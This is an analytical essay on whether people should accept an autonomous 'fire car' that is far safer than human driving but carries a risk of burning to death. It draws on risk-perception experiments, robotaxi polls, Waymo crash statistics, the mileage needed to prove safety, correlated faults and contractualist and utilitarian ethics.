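A survey could also ask about money. Toubia and colleagues told some participants they had been exposed to a fatal virus and had a one in 1,000 chance of catching it, then asked how much they would pay for an injection that removed the risk. Others said how much someone would have to pay them to join a vaccine trial that carried the same risk of death. Participants answered on a ten-point scale of dollar amounts. The average for removing the risk was 3.27, where 3 meant $1,000 and 4 meant $10,000. The average for accepting it was 6.82, where 6 meant $100,000 and 7 meant $250,000.

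Averages on such a scale don't convert exactly into dollars, but the gap is far larger than the fire car's six- to tenfold advantage. Someone who thinks of crashes as a risk to get rid of and fire as a risk to take on could therefore refuse the fire car, even if they thought the two deaths equally bad. Part of the gap has other causes. People can demand any sum but can pay only what they can afford or borrow, and many would object to being experimental subjects. Even so, people are likely to respond less favorably to "Would you accept a one in 70,000 chance of burning to death?" than to "Would you like to cut your risk from one in 7,000 to one in 70,000?"

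In the same experiment, when the injection lowered the risk from four in 1,000 to three in 1,000, the average offer fell to 2.20, even though the injection still prevented one death per 1,000 people. People will pay extra to bring a risk down to zero, which the fire car doesn't do.

### One car or two

In 1996 Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was as good as new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, $27 against $19. People who saw only one offered $20 if it was the larger and $24 if it was the smaller. Without a comparison, they had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot, so they relied more on the condition of the cover, which was easy to judge.

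The fire car's death rate is like the number of entries, and the fire is like the torn cover. Someone who considers the car alone can easily imagine burning but has little sense of whether one in 70,000 is good or bad. Comparing it with an ordinary car's one in 7,000 makes the difference obvious. This comparison is also more realistic for people who will travel by car either way.

Seeing both risks doesn't persuade everyone to choose the smaller one. Toubia and colleagues described a flu with a 10 per cent chance of killing the participant and a vaccine that prevented it but had a 5 per cent chance of killing them. Although participants saw both figures, 45 per cent refused the vaccine. Betrayal and omission bias could both have contributed. The researchers had also built "digital twins" of the participants, AI models that answer new questions based on a person's earlier answers. Only 4 per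 cent of the twins refused the vaccine, so testing the fire car on simulated people might seriously underestimate how many real people would refuse it.

A question that gives no safety figures may only show which option people already trust. YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver at the same price and convenience, and 85 per cent chose the human driver. In the same survey, 59 per cent said they would not feel comfortable riding in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. Many of the others still preferred a human driver.

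The timing of a survey could matter as much as its wording. In another experiment that Toubia and colleagues repeated, people rated a surgeon's decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.66 when the patient survived an operation that kills 8 per cent of patients, and 0.88 when the patient died in one that kills 2 per cent. People thought better of the riskier decision because the patient survived. People surveyed in the week after a fatal fire would probably support the fire car less than people surveyed a month earlier, although they would have learned nothing about the risk from the fire.

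### How many times safer

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various rates of traffic risk for self-driving or human-driven vehicles. They plotted the percentage who accepted each rate against the logarithm of the rate. On such a plot, every tenfold fall in risk raises acceptance by the same number of percentage points.

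The researchers drew two standards from these curves. To be "tolerable", a self-driving vehicle needed the same level of acceptance as a human-driven one, which required it to be four to five times as safe. To be "broadly acceptable", it needed acceptance from over half of the respondents, which required its risk to be about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk. The two figures differ so much because the researchers set different thresholds for acceptance.

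A fire car that is ten times safer would be tolerable but not broadly acceptable. If fires bothered people no more than crashes, these curves would put its acceptance somewhat above that of present-day driving but still below half. This implies that fewer than half of the respondents accepted the present risk of human driving either. People may take a risk every day that they wouldn't call acceptable in a survey, so a majority against the fire car in such a survey would not show that most people would refuse to ride in it.

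Rafe and Das cite a later experiment, by Liu and other colleagues in 2020, in which people wanted self-driving vehicles to be much safer than human drivers. But even a promise of perfect safety may not persuade many people. According to TechYes, the market research group Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report asked 2,081 American consumers in March 2026 whether they would ride in a robotaxi, and 53 per cent said no. When it then told people to assume that the technology was "100 percent safe", the answers changed little. Either they didn't believe the assumption, or they had reasons unrelated to safety. A survey about the fire car would face the same problem, so it should ask people afterwards what they thought the risk really was.

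### Passengers and voters

Asking people whether they would ride in the car is different from asking whether others should be allowed to. In *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, Zackova and Romportl (2018) studied how this change of perspective affects answers to a dilemma in which an autonomous car must kill either its passenger or a pedestrian. They randomly assigned 430 Czechs to one of two versions. In the "sitting" version, participants imagined themselves as the passenger. In the "voting" version, they imagined voting in a national vote on how all such cars should behave. The researchers concluded that the voting version was less biased and recommended it for public debates.

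Their respondents were mostly young (median age 25) and unusually well educated, and many came from the researchers' own university. The recommendation also makes more sense for laws than for the choice to ride. Voters should arguably set aside their own position, but a person deciding whether to get into the fire car has good reason to think about their own safety. If people answered the two versions differently for the fire car, both answers could be right.

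Taking the voter's point of view doesn't remove every bias. Toubia and colleagues asked whether a country should ban a car that is eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle. On a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 6 (definitely yes), Americans gave an average of 4.46 when the car was German and the ban was in the United States. When the car was a Ford and the ban was in Germany, the average was 4.11. Answers to a survey about banning the fire car might also depend on which country the carmaker is from.

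The answer also depends on who is asked. Rafe and Das cite a 2018 study by Lynn Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed autonomous vehicles more favourably than drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists would gain most from a car that never hits anybody, so a survey limited to drivers would probably underestimate support for allowing the fire car.

### The polls of 2026

The year's polls were about real autonomous cars and didn't state a death rate, but their questions differed. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable* is based on a February survey, and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) on a May survey of 1,112 Americans. YouGov (2026) also asked 5,168 adults in Britain in January about the law and about riding in the cars, and it surveyed 1,053 Londoners in June for the London Assembly. USC Schaeffer, a policy institute at the University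 of Southern California, surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May. Fox 4 News' *Poll* (2026) reported a Texas survey by the group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Pew Research Center | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
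| US, YouGov | Enthusiasm for "the development of driverless cars" | 11% very, 21% somewhat, 24% not very, 37% not at all |
| Britain, YouGov | Whether they "should or should not be allowed on British roads" | 20% should, 62% should not |
| Britain, YouGov | Willingness to be a passenger if they were allowed | 23% willing, 68% unwilling |
| London, London Assembly | Support for their use in London | 29% support, 42% oppose |
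| London, London Assembly | Likelihood of using them if available | 29% likely |
| Los Angeles County, USC Schaeffer | Safety from crashes | 9% safe or very safe |
| Texas, Fox 4 News | Whether autonomous vehicles are safe | 36% yes in Austin, 25% in Dallas, 22% in Houston |
| Texas, Fox 4 News | Making companies report all collisions | 80–83% in favour |
| Texas, Fox 4 News | Mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions | 72–79% in favour |

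There is little sign in the British figures that people would allow others to ride in a car they would refuse themselves. About as many people were willing to ride as thought the cars should be legal, and in London the two figures were equal. But these may not be the same people. Someone who opposes the cars because of lost jobs might still find one convenient. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that job losses are what British people fear most about the cars. This objection is unrelated to fire, but it would apply to the fire car too.

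In a Los Angeles survey, fewer residents rated robotaxis safe than human-driven ride-hailing when the question was about crashes, but more did when it was about harassment and crime. Only 9 per cent considered robotaxis safe from crashes, which *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes as the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. LAist gives the figure for ride-hailing with a human driver as 12 per cent, so most people weren't confident about that either. On harassment and crime, 23 per cent rated robotaxis safe, compared with 17 per cent for services such as Uber. Among women, the figures were 21 and 13 per cent.

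Fox 4 News reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stricter standards. People who love robotaxis can still want companies to report crashes, and a question about fines for malfunctions gives respondents little reason to say no. Someone who sees only the strong support for reporting and fines could misread it as opposition to the cars.

International comparisons have to use the same question in every country. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November, measured comfort and found Britons the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used 2024 surveys from 29 countries and found that 57 per cent of people were uncomfortable about riding in one. People in Japan and South Korea were more at ease than most,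 and those in the Philippines were the most concerned. But across the three uses of AI that the report covers, differences between countries explained only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes, so nationality is a poor explanation of why one person refuses to ride and another agrees.

People can be uncomfortable with self-driving cars without believing that they are dangerous. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with them but tended to think they would one day be as safe as human-driven cars. Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Scripps News, October 2026) reported that Americans may be warming to the cars, though many aren't ready to give up the wheel completely. This is compatible with Pew's 71 per cent, because someone can become more open to a technology and still be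 uncomfortable with it.

Rafe and Das found that people who worried more about local drivers were hardly any keener on AI drivers overall. They were also warier of AI in general, whether they drove rarely or often. Campaigners may therefore gain little support by reminding people how badly humans drive. This was a single survey and not an experiment, so it can't rule out that a well-chosen reminder would work. But it does suggest that opening a question with the dangers of human driving could make people more anxious about everything, including the autonomous car.

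### Stated refusals and real rides

Most people who answer these polls have never been in an autonomous car, so they are predicting how they would feel in one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) puts the share who have at one in twenty, and Batur and Pendyala's survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March puts it at about one in fourteen. In Los Angeles County, 5 per cent of residents had used a robotaxi in the previous year, while 28 per cent had used a service with human drivers.

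Meanwhile, more people are riding in autonomous cars. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Waymo's ridership at more than 250,000 paid rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that it had passed half a million by November 2026. Some passengers paid extra to ride with Waymo. In the spring of 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft.

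These figures are compatible with the polls. If 85 per cent of people prefer a human driver, the other 15 per cent are more than enough to fill a few thousand robotaxis, and frequent customers account for many of the rides. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it. Some people may disapprove of a robotaxi company and still want to use its cars.

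People who already trust autonomous cars are more willing to try one, so riders could look far more positive than everyone else even if riding changed nobody's views. In Pew's February survey, 23 per cent of adults were at least somewhat comfortable with the idea of riding in one, and 5 per cent had done so. If all the riders were comfortable beforehand and stayed that way, 100 per cent of riders would be comfortable, compared with 19 per cent of everyone else (18 ÷ 95). A pollster could easily mistake this gap for an effect of riding.

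Measuring the same people before and after a ride is better. In 2018 Zhigang Xu and colleagues gave 300 students a ride in a partly automated car, and the students' trust in the technology rose. Rafe and Das mention related research on road tests in which people's acceptance depended on both how they felt during the ride and how well they thought the car performed. But everyone in such a study has agreed to ride, so it can't show how a ride would affect people who refuse. Researchers could learn more by offering free rides to a random half of a large group and later comparing the two halves, including those who turned the offer down.

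Surveys that track opinion across a whole city avoid some of this problem because they include people who have never ridden in a robotaxi. The San Francisco campaign group GrowSF found that support for robotaxis among the city's voters rose from 44 per cent in September 2023 to 67 per cent in July 2025. Over that period, Waymo opened its service there to everyone, and its rival Cruise, whose car had dragged a pedestrian, shut down its robotaxi business. Either event could have improved opinion, as could seeing the cars every day.

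Experience might well make people more willing to use the fire car, but for the poor reason that they had not seen it catch fire. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. When people read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss. When they had to learn the odds by trying out both options, only 28 per cent did, partly because many of them had rarely or never seen the large loss.

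The fire car's passengers would see even less of the danger. If the car gave half a million ten-mile rides a week, somebody would die in it about once every three years. Almost every passenger would have a pleasant trip and might find it reassuring, but a safe ride would be almost as likely if the car were ten times more dangerous. Even someone who rode in it every day for years would still have to rely on the published death rate to judge its safety.

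## Whether the safety figure can be believed

In the thought experiment, the published death rate is true by definition. A real buyer would get the figure from the company selling the car, which profits from a low number and could be wrong even if it were honest. Some refusals that seem to come from fear may therefore come from doubt about the figure, and even a small doubt can justify them.

Suppose a buyer thinks the advertised risk of one in 70,000 a year is probably right, but sees a probability p that the true risk is k times higher. The buyer's overall risk is then

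[(1 − p) + kp] ÷ 70,000

An average occupant's yearly risk in human-driven cars, about one in 11,200, is 6.25 times the advertised figure. Driving is therefore the safer choice if

p > 5.25 ÷ (k − 1)

If fires might be a hundred times more common than advertised, a buyer is justified in refusing the car once they put the chance of that at just over 5 per cent. If fires might be only ten times more common, the chance has to exceed 58 per cent. A one in fifteen suspicion of a disastrous fault or a cover-up is therefore a good reason to refuse, but ordinary sales exaggeration is a weak one.

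Survey respondents can have the same doubt without mentioning it, as some may have when a poll told them to assume that robotaxis were completely safe. Someone who reads "one in 70,000" but assumes a larger risk is answering a different question, and researchers may mistakenly attribute the refusal to dread or betrayal. This doubt is reasonable, because nobody guarantees a probability outside a thought experiment. Researchers could measure its effect by telling some participants that the figure comes from the carmaker and others that it comes from ten years of public death records. If more people accept the car when told that the figure comes from death records, doubt explains some of the refusals.

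### How many miles prove a death rate

A buyer who distrusts the company could ignore its figure and count deaths instead. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive before that count could show how safe they are.

The simplest case is a car that has killed nobody so far. If r is the chance of a death on any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). A clean record is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous car would be unlikely to have one, and statisticians usually take "unlikely" to mean a 5 per cent chance:

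e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ n, there would have been a better than 95 per cent chance of at least one death by now. So after n miles without a death, 3 ÷ n is the 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate. To show that a car is safer than American traffic in 2024, at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, takes

3 ÷ (1.19 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 250 million miles

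without a death. Showing a tenth of that rate takes about 2.5 billion. Kalra and Paddock's own answer was 275 million, because they used the 2013 rate of 1.09. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

The fire car would have a 74 per cent chance of passing the easier of these tests, 250 million miles without a death, because it would cause 0.3 deaths on average over that distance. It would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the harder one, 2.5 billion miles without a death, because it would cause three on average. A company could therefore advertise a tenfold improvement truthfully and still be unable to prove it this way. A single death would also raise the distance required for the easier test to about 400 million miles.

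Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. At the fire car's rate it would take about 81 billion miles, or three centuries of half a million ten-mile rides a week. A company would also need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers.

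Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety in this way before selling them. Waymo has since driven about 275 million miles, the distance they calculated was needed, but it did so mainly by running a taxi service, so the public was exposed to the risk before anyone had measured it.

The 3 ÷ n rule uses the car's mileage and leaves out anything else people know about it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, recommends asking how much the driving adds to the confidence people had beforehand. A very suspicious buyer might think it equally likely that the fire car is as safe as advertised or a hundred times worse. The chance of driving 25 million miles without a death is 97 per cent if the car is as safe as advertised and 5 per cent if it is a hundred times worse. After such a record, the buyer's doubt should fall from 50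 per cent to 5, which is just low enough to make riding the safer choice. Suspicions of a very high death rate would give the strongest reason to refuse the car, but they also take the fewest miles to test.

All these calculations assume that the risk per mile stays the same. A software update may make the car safer or more dangerous, and a company that restarted its count after every update might never reach 250 million miles. Streets and weather also differ between cities, so a good record on easy roads is weak evidence of safety on harder ones. The fire car's batteries might become more dangerous as they age, which nobody could learn from a fleet of new cars. The death rate for human-driven cars changes too. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

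### What Waymo has shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It starts with police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. People don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for them. It takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and counts them regardless of fault.

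By this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The improvement varied by type of crash:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
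| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Most of the remaining crashes are rear-end collisions, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The Waymo was in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes they considered serious enough to report to the police.

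The peer-reviewed papers come from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers. In 2024 the same team found an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction has stayed at about 80 per cent while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

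Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for the result to be statistically meaningful. Its percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. It doesn't say how many of the three were fatal. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's distance. If all three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, average human drivers would do as well by luck about 15 per cent of the time, but if none was, they would very rarely do so. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million Waymo miles, but average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

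Injuries are only indirect evidence about deaths, since even the fire car would have a perfect injury record. If every Waymo also had the fire car's risk of combustion, there would be a 72 per cent chance that nobody had burned to death in 271 million miles, even if someone had been aboard for every mile.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. That is good evidence that Waymo's cars would prevent many of the deaths human drivers cause. But the simulations were based on crashes that human drivers had already had, so they can't reveal a new cause of death, such as a random fire.

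### Disputes over the comparison

Zipper's (2026) claim in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* still holds for deaths, but it is hard to defend for injuries after the IIHS study. Zipper adds that even if robotaxis prove less dangerous, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Waymo replies that society can pursue several at once, but neither point helps a passenger choose between a robotaxi and a human driver.

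Koopman worries that a better average could hide more danger to pedestrians. Waymo's figures partly ease that worry, since pedestrian injuries fell by 93 per cent. Teoh and colleagues' figures for cyclists are less reassuring. They counted three police-reportable crashes, slightly more per mile than human drivers had, but three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse.

Critics can dispute the human crash rate more easily than Waymo's. As Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out, Waymo knows how often its own cars crash but has to estimate how often people do. Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries, its 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent.

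Teoh and colleagues made the opposite correction. Instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total, they removed minor ones from the robotaxi total. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They decided that 22 per cent were possibly serious enough. The two methods produce very different crash rates but almost the same reduction:

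| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% |

The agreement is weaker in individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76 per cent fewer. For police-reportable crashes of every severity, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, although on few miles. Waymo compares its cars with drivers in the neighbourhoods it serves most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas. If Waymo drives mostly on more dangerous streets, comparing it with a whole urban area understates its advantage.

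Some of the fall in injuries comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. The rate at which the Waymo's own airbags went off is a better measure for a rider. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars can't explain a fall in that rate. By Waymo's count, it was 0.05 per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human-driven cars, a reduction of 95 per cent.

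The matching also leaves out some differences between roads. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The speed limit was missing for almost a quarter of the human crashes, but the gap is still large. Crashes on slower roads are less likely to be fatal. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways and covers cities with hardly any snow, so it is weak evidence for how safe the cars would be on fast roads in winter.

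Some arguments against Waymo also compare mismatched figures. In 2022 the police recorded 5.9 million crashes in the United States, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company's total counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the crash rate would make a fleet whose vehicles crash as often as human-driven ones look about 75 per cent more dangerous.

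People who would otherwise take an Uber might prefer to see Waymo compared with professional drivers. A group called Impact NYC concluded that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire cars, though fewer injury crashes overall. In July 2026, Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejected the finding. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that the comparison could change a great deal if the two sets of records defined a serious injury differently. Waymo says no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers would support a proper comparison across many kinds of crash.

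The most basic objection is that the mileage comes from Waymo, and even Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's figure. But the 81 per cent reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven fewer than 10 million of the 50 million miles it reported. A discrepancy that large would be hard to hide from passengers, staff and insurers. Waymo also publishes its crash list and mileage by area, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

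Pooling every software version could hide a recent decline in safety. Almost four-fifths of Waymo's miles date from after January 2025, so the total mostly reflects fairly recent software, but the average could still hide one bad update. Waymo replies, correctly, that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain. The overall record is therefore better evidence about safety over the past few years than about the safety of a ride today.

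Other companies' cars deserve less confidence. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, but couldn't calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all the companies that report to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than people do. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes some of the public's distrust to inconsistent reporting. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Someone could reasonably accept a ride from Waymo and refuse one from a company that doesn't publish its mileage.

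### One fault in many cars

The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that deaths happen independently, so that each mile is a separate test. But thousands of cars can run the same software or have batteries from the same factory, so one defect can affect them all. Two fleets with the same expected number of deaths can therefore have very different worst years.

A fleet of 700,000 fire cars, each travelling 12,000 miles a year, should have ten deaths a year at an annual rate of one death for every 70,000 cars. The fires might be independent. Alternatively, the cars might normally be harmless, but with a 1 per cent chance each year that the factory sends out a batch of 1,000 cars with a faulty battery. Every car in such a batch burns that year and kills one person. The expected number of deaths a year is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

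| | Independent fires | Bad batch |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Average yearly risk per car | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Most years | 4 to 16 deaths | No deaths |
| Worst year in a typical century | About 19 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Chance of ten years without a fire | Practically none | 90% |

A rider who knows these figures but not which cars are faulty has no more reason to refuse one version than the other, but a rider who has to infer the risk from the record is much worse off with the bad batch. Ten years without a fire would amount to 84 billion miles, more than thirty times the distance that the 3 ÷ n rule requires for the fire car, but only ten tests of whether the factory will produce a bad batch. The 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly chance of a bad batch would then be 26 per cent, which would mean about 260 expected deaths a year. The fire car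 could therefore still be four times as deadly as ordinary cars, which would kill about 63 occupants over the same yearly distance.

To rule out a bad batch, someone would have to inspect the batteries and the factory, because more driving by the same cars wouldn't help. Software poses a similar problem, since an update can reach every car at once. Kalra and Paddock also mention cyberattacks that could affect many cars at once. Real robotaxis have already had shared faults with milder results. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars after minor collisions in May 2025.

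A shared fault can also be easier to stop than independent accidents. If the 1,000 faulty cars burned at different times during the year, the company might notice a pattern after ten fires and take the rest off the road. The expected number of deaths would then fall from ten a year to one every ten years. If the fires were independent, there would be no faulty group to withdraw. But if an update caused every faulty car to burn on the same morning, the company would have no time to act.

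## Whether lower risk for everyone settles the moral question

Even a buyer who had inspected the factory and believed the safety figure could object to the fire car on moral grounds. It saves lives, but it also kills people who would otherwise have lived. Anyone who defends the car has to explain why those people, or their families, should accept those deaths.

### Adding up the deaths

A utilitarian thinks we should choose whatever leads to the greatest expected total of well-being, no matter who gets it. Applied to the fire car, the argument has four premises:

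1. Human-driven traffic kills about 39,000 Americans a year, and fire cars covering the same miles would kill about 3,900.
2. Burning to death is less than ten times as bad as dying in a crash.
3. No other available option would do better.
4. We ought to choose the available option with the greatest expected well-being.

So we ought to replace human-driven cars with fire cars. Research on dreaded deaths supports the claim about burning, since the premiums people put on avoiding such deaths were far below tenfold.

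*The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate*, a November 2025 opinion piece in Streetsblog USA, disputes the claim that nothing else would do better than autonomous cars. It rejects "fewer" deaths as a goal because protected cycle lanes, speed limiters and automatic brakes could together end road deaths. That is a good reason not to treat today's roads as the only alternative. But a city could adopt both these measures and autonomous cars, and until it has built the lanes, anyone who refuses the car still has to travel on today's roads.

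Most of the philosophical objections are to adding up well-being across people, which safety engineers do routinely. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives the example of a reactor with a 0.01 per cent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which counts as one expected death. At the time, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million. Goodall warns that this figure applies to anticipated deaths, not to particular people. Paying $9.4 million doesn't give anyone the right to kill someone, and most people wouldn't consult the figure before rescuing trapped miners.

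The fire car's deaths are anticipated, but they would fall on different people from those who die in crashes now. Each year, about 39,000 people would be spared death in a crash, while 3,900 others would burn to death. With 39,254 road deaths in a population of about 340 million, an American has roughly a one in 8,700 chance of dying on the roads in a given year, so probably none of the 3,900 would otherwise have died in a crash that year.

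Critics of utilitarianism say that one person's gain can't make up for another's loss. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing many other people a mild headache. A utilitarian has to let Ann die if there are enough headaches, which most people think is plainly wrong. Ann would lose her life, while no one else would suffer more than a mild headache. The fire car is an easier case for the utilitarian because both options involve deaths. Still, a better argument for the car would not weigh some people's lives against others'.

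### A gain for each person

There is such an argument if the fire car lowers everybody's risk. Someone with the average occupant's risk has a one in 11,200 chance of dying in a human-driven car this year and a one in 70,000 chance in the fire car. Suppose that surviving in full health is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. The expected values are then

human-driven car: 10 × (1 − 1/11,200) ≈ 9.9991

fire car: 10 × (1 − 1/70,000) ≈ 9.9999

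The difference in risk is tiny, but it favours the fire car, so a mother who cared only about her daughter's interests would put her in it. If the same is true of every other person, then choosing the car for everyone is the best choice for each of them, and nobody's interests are sacrificed for anyone else's.

The principle behind this, which philosophers call ex ante Pareto, is that we should choose an option if it has a higher expected value for every person than any alternative. "Ex ante" means judging an arrangement by each person's chances beforehand, and "ex post" means judging it by what happens to each person afterwards. When someone burns, the people who chose the car could tell her family, in Rüger's words, that "we did what was in your own best interest", whereas a utilitarian could say only that other people's survival outweighed hers.

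The argument assumes that everyone's risk falls and that nobody considers burning to death more than about six times as bad as dying in a crash. Both assumptions fail for some people, and some philosophers think the argument is unsound even when both assumptions hold.

### What the person who burns could say

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, the view that an act is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects. Any one person can reject a policy on their own behalf, but people can't combine small complaints to outweigh a large one. The right policy is the one that makes the largest individual complaint as small as possible. Scanlon's theory was a response to cases such as Ann and the headaches, where the outcomes are certain. What counts as a complaint is less clear when a policy gives everyone a small chance of death.

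In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick answered this with a story about a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated with one of three vaccines:

- The leg vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of the child's legs.
- The chance vaccine gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.
- The gene vaccine saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail in 1,000 others, and doctors already know which ones.

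Frick thinks the strength of a person's complaint should depend on their prospects beforehand. Each child's complaint against the chance vaccine is only 0.1 per cent as strong as a complaint against certain death, and so weaker than one against losing the use of a leg. He therefore prefers the chance vaccine to the leg vaccine, and the leg vaccine to the gene vaccine.

An ex post contractualist considers how things will turn out. About a thousand children will die under the chance vaccine, and each will lose far more than a leg, so the leg vaccine is the right choice even though it disables a million children. Scanlon took the ex post view in his 1998 book, but he has since changed his mind and credited an early version of Frick's article with the change.

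An ex post contractualist could accept the fire car, even though it resembles the chance vaccine, because the choice between the fire car and human driving has no option like the leg vaccine. People die either way, and some people who die in ordinary crashes also burn, so the worst complaint is about equally strong on both sides. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie of this kind, which favors the fire car because it would kill 3,900 people rather than 39,000.

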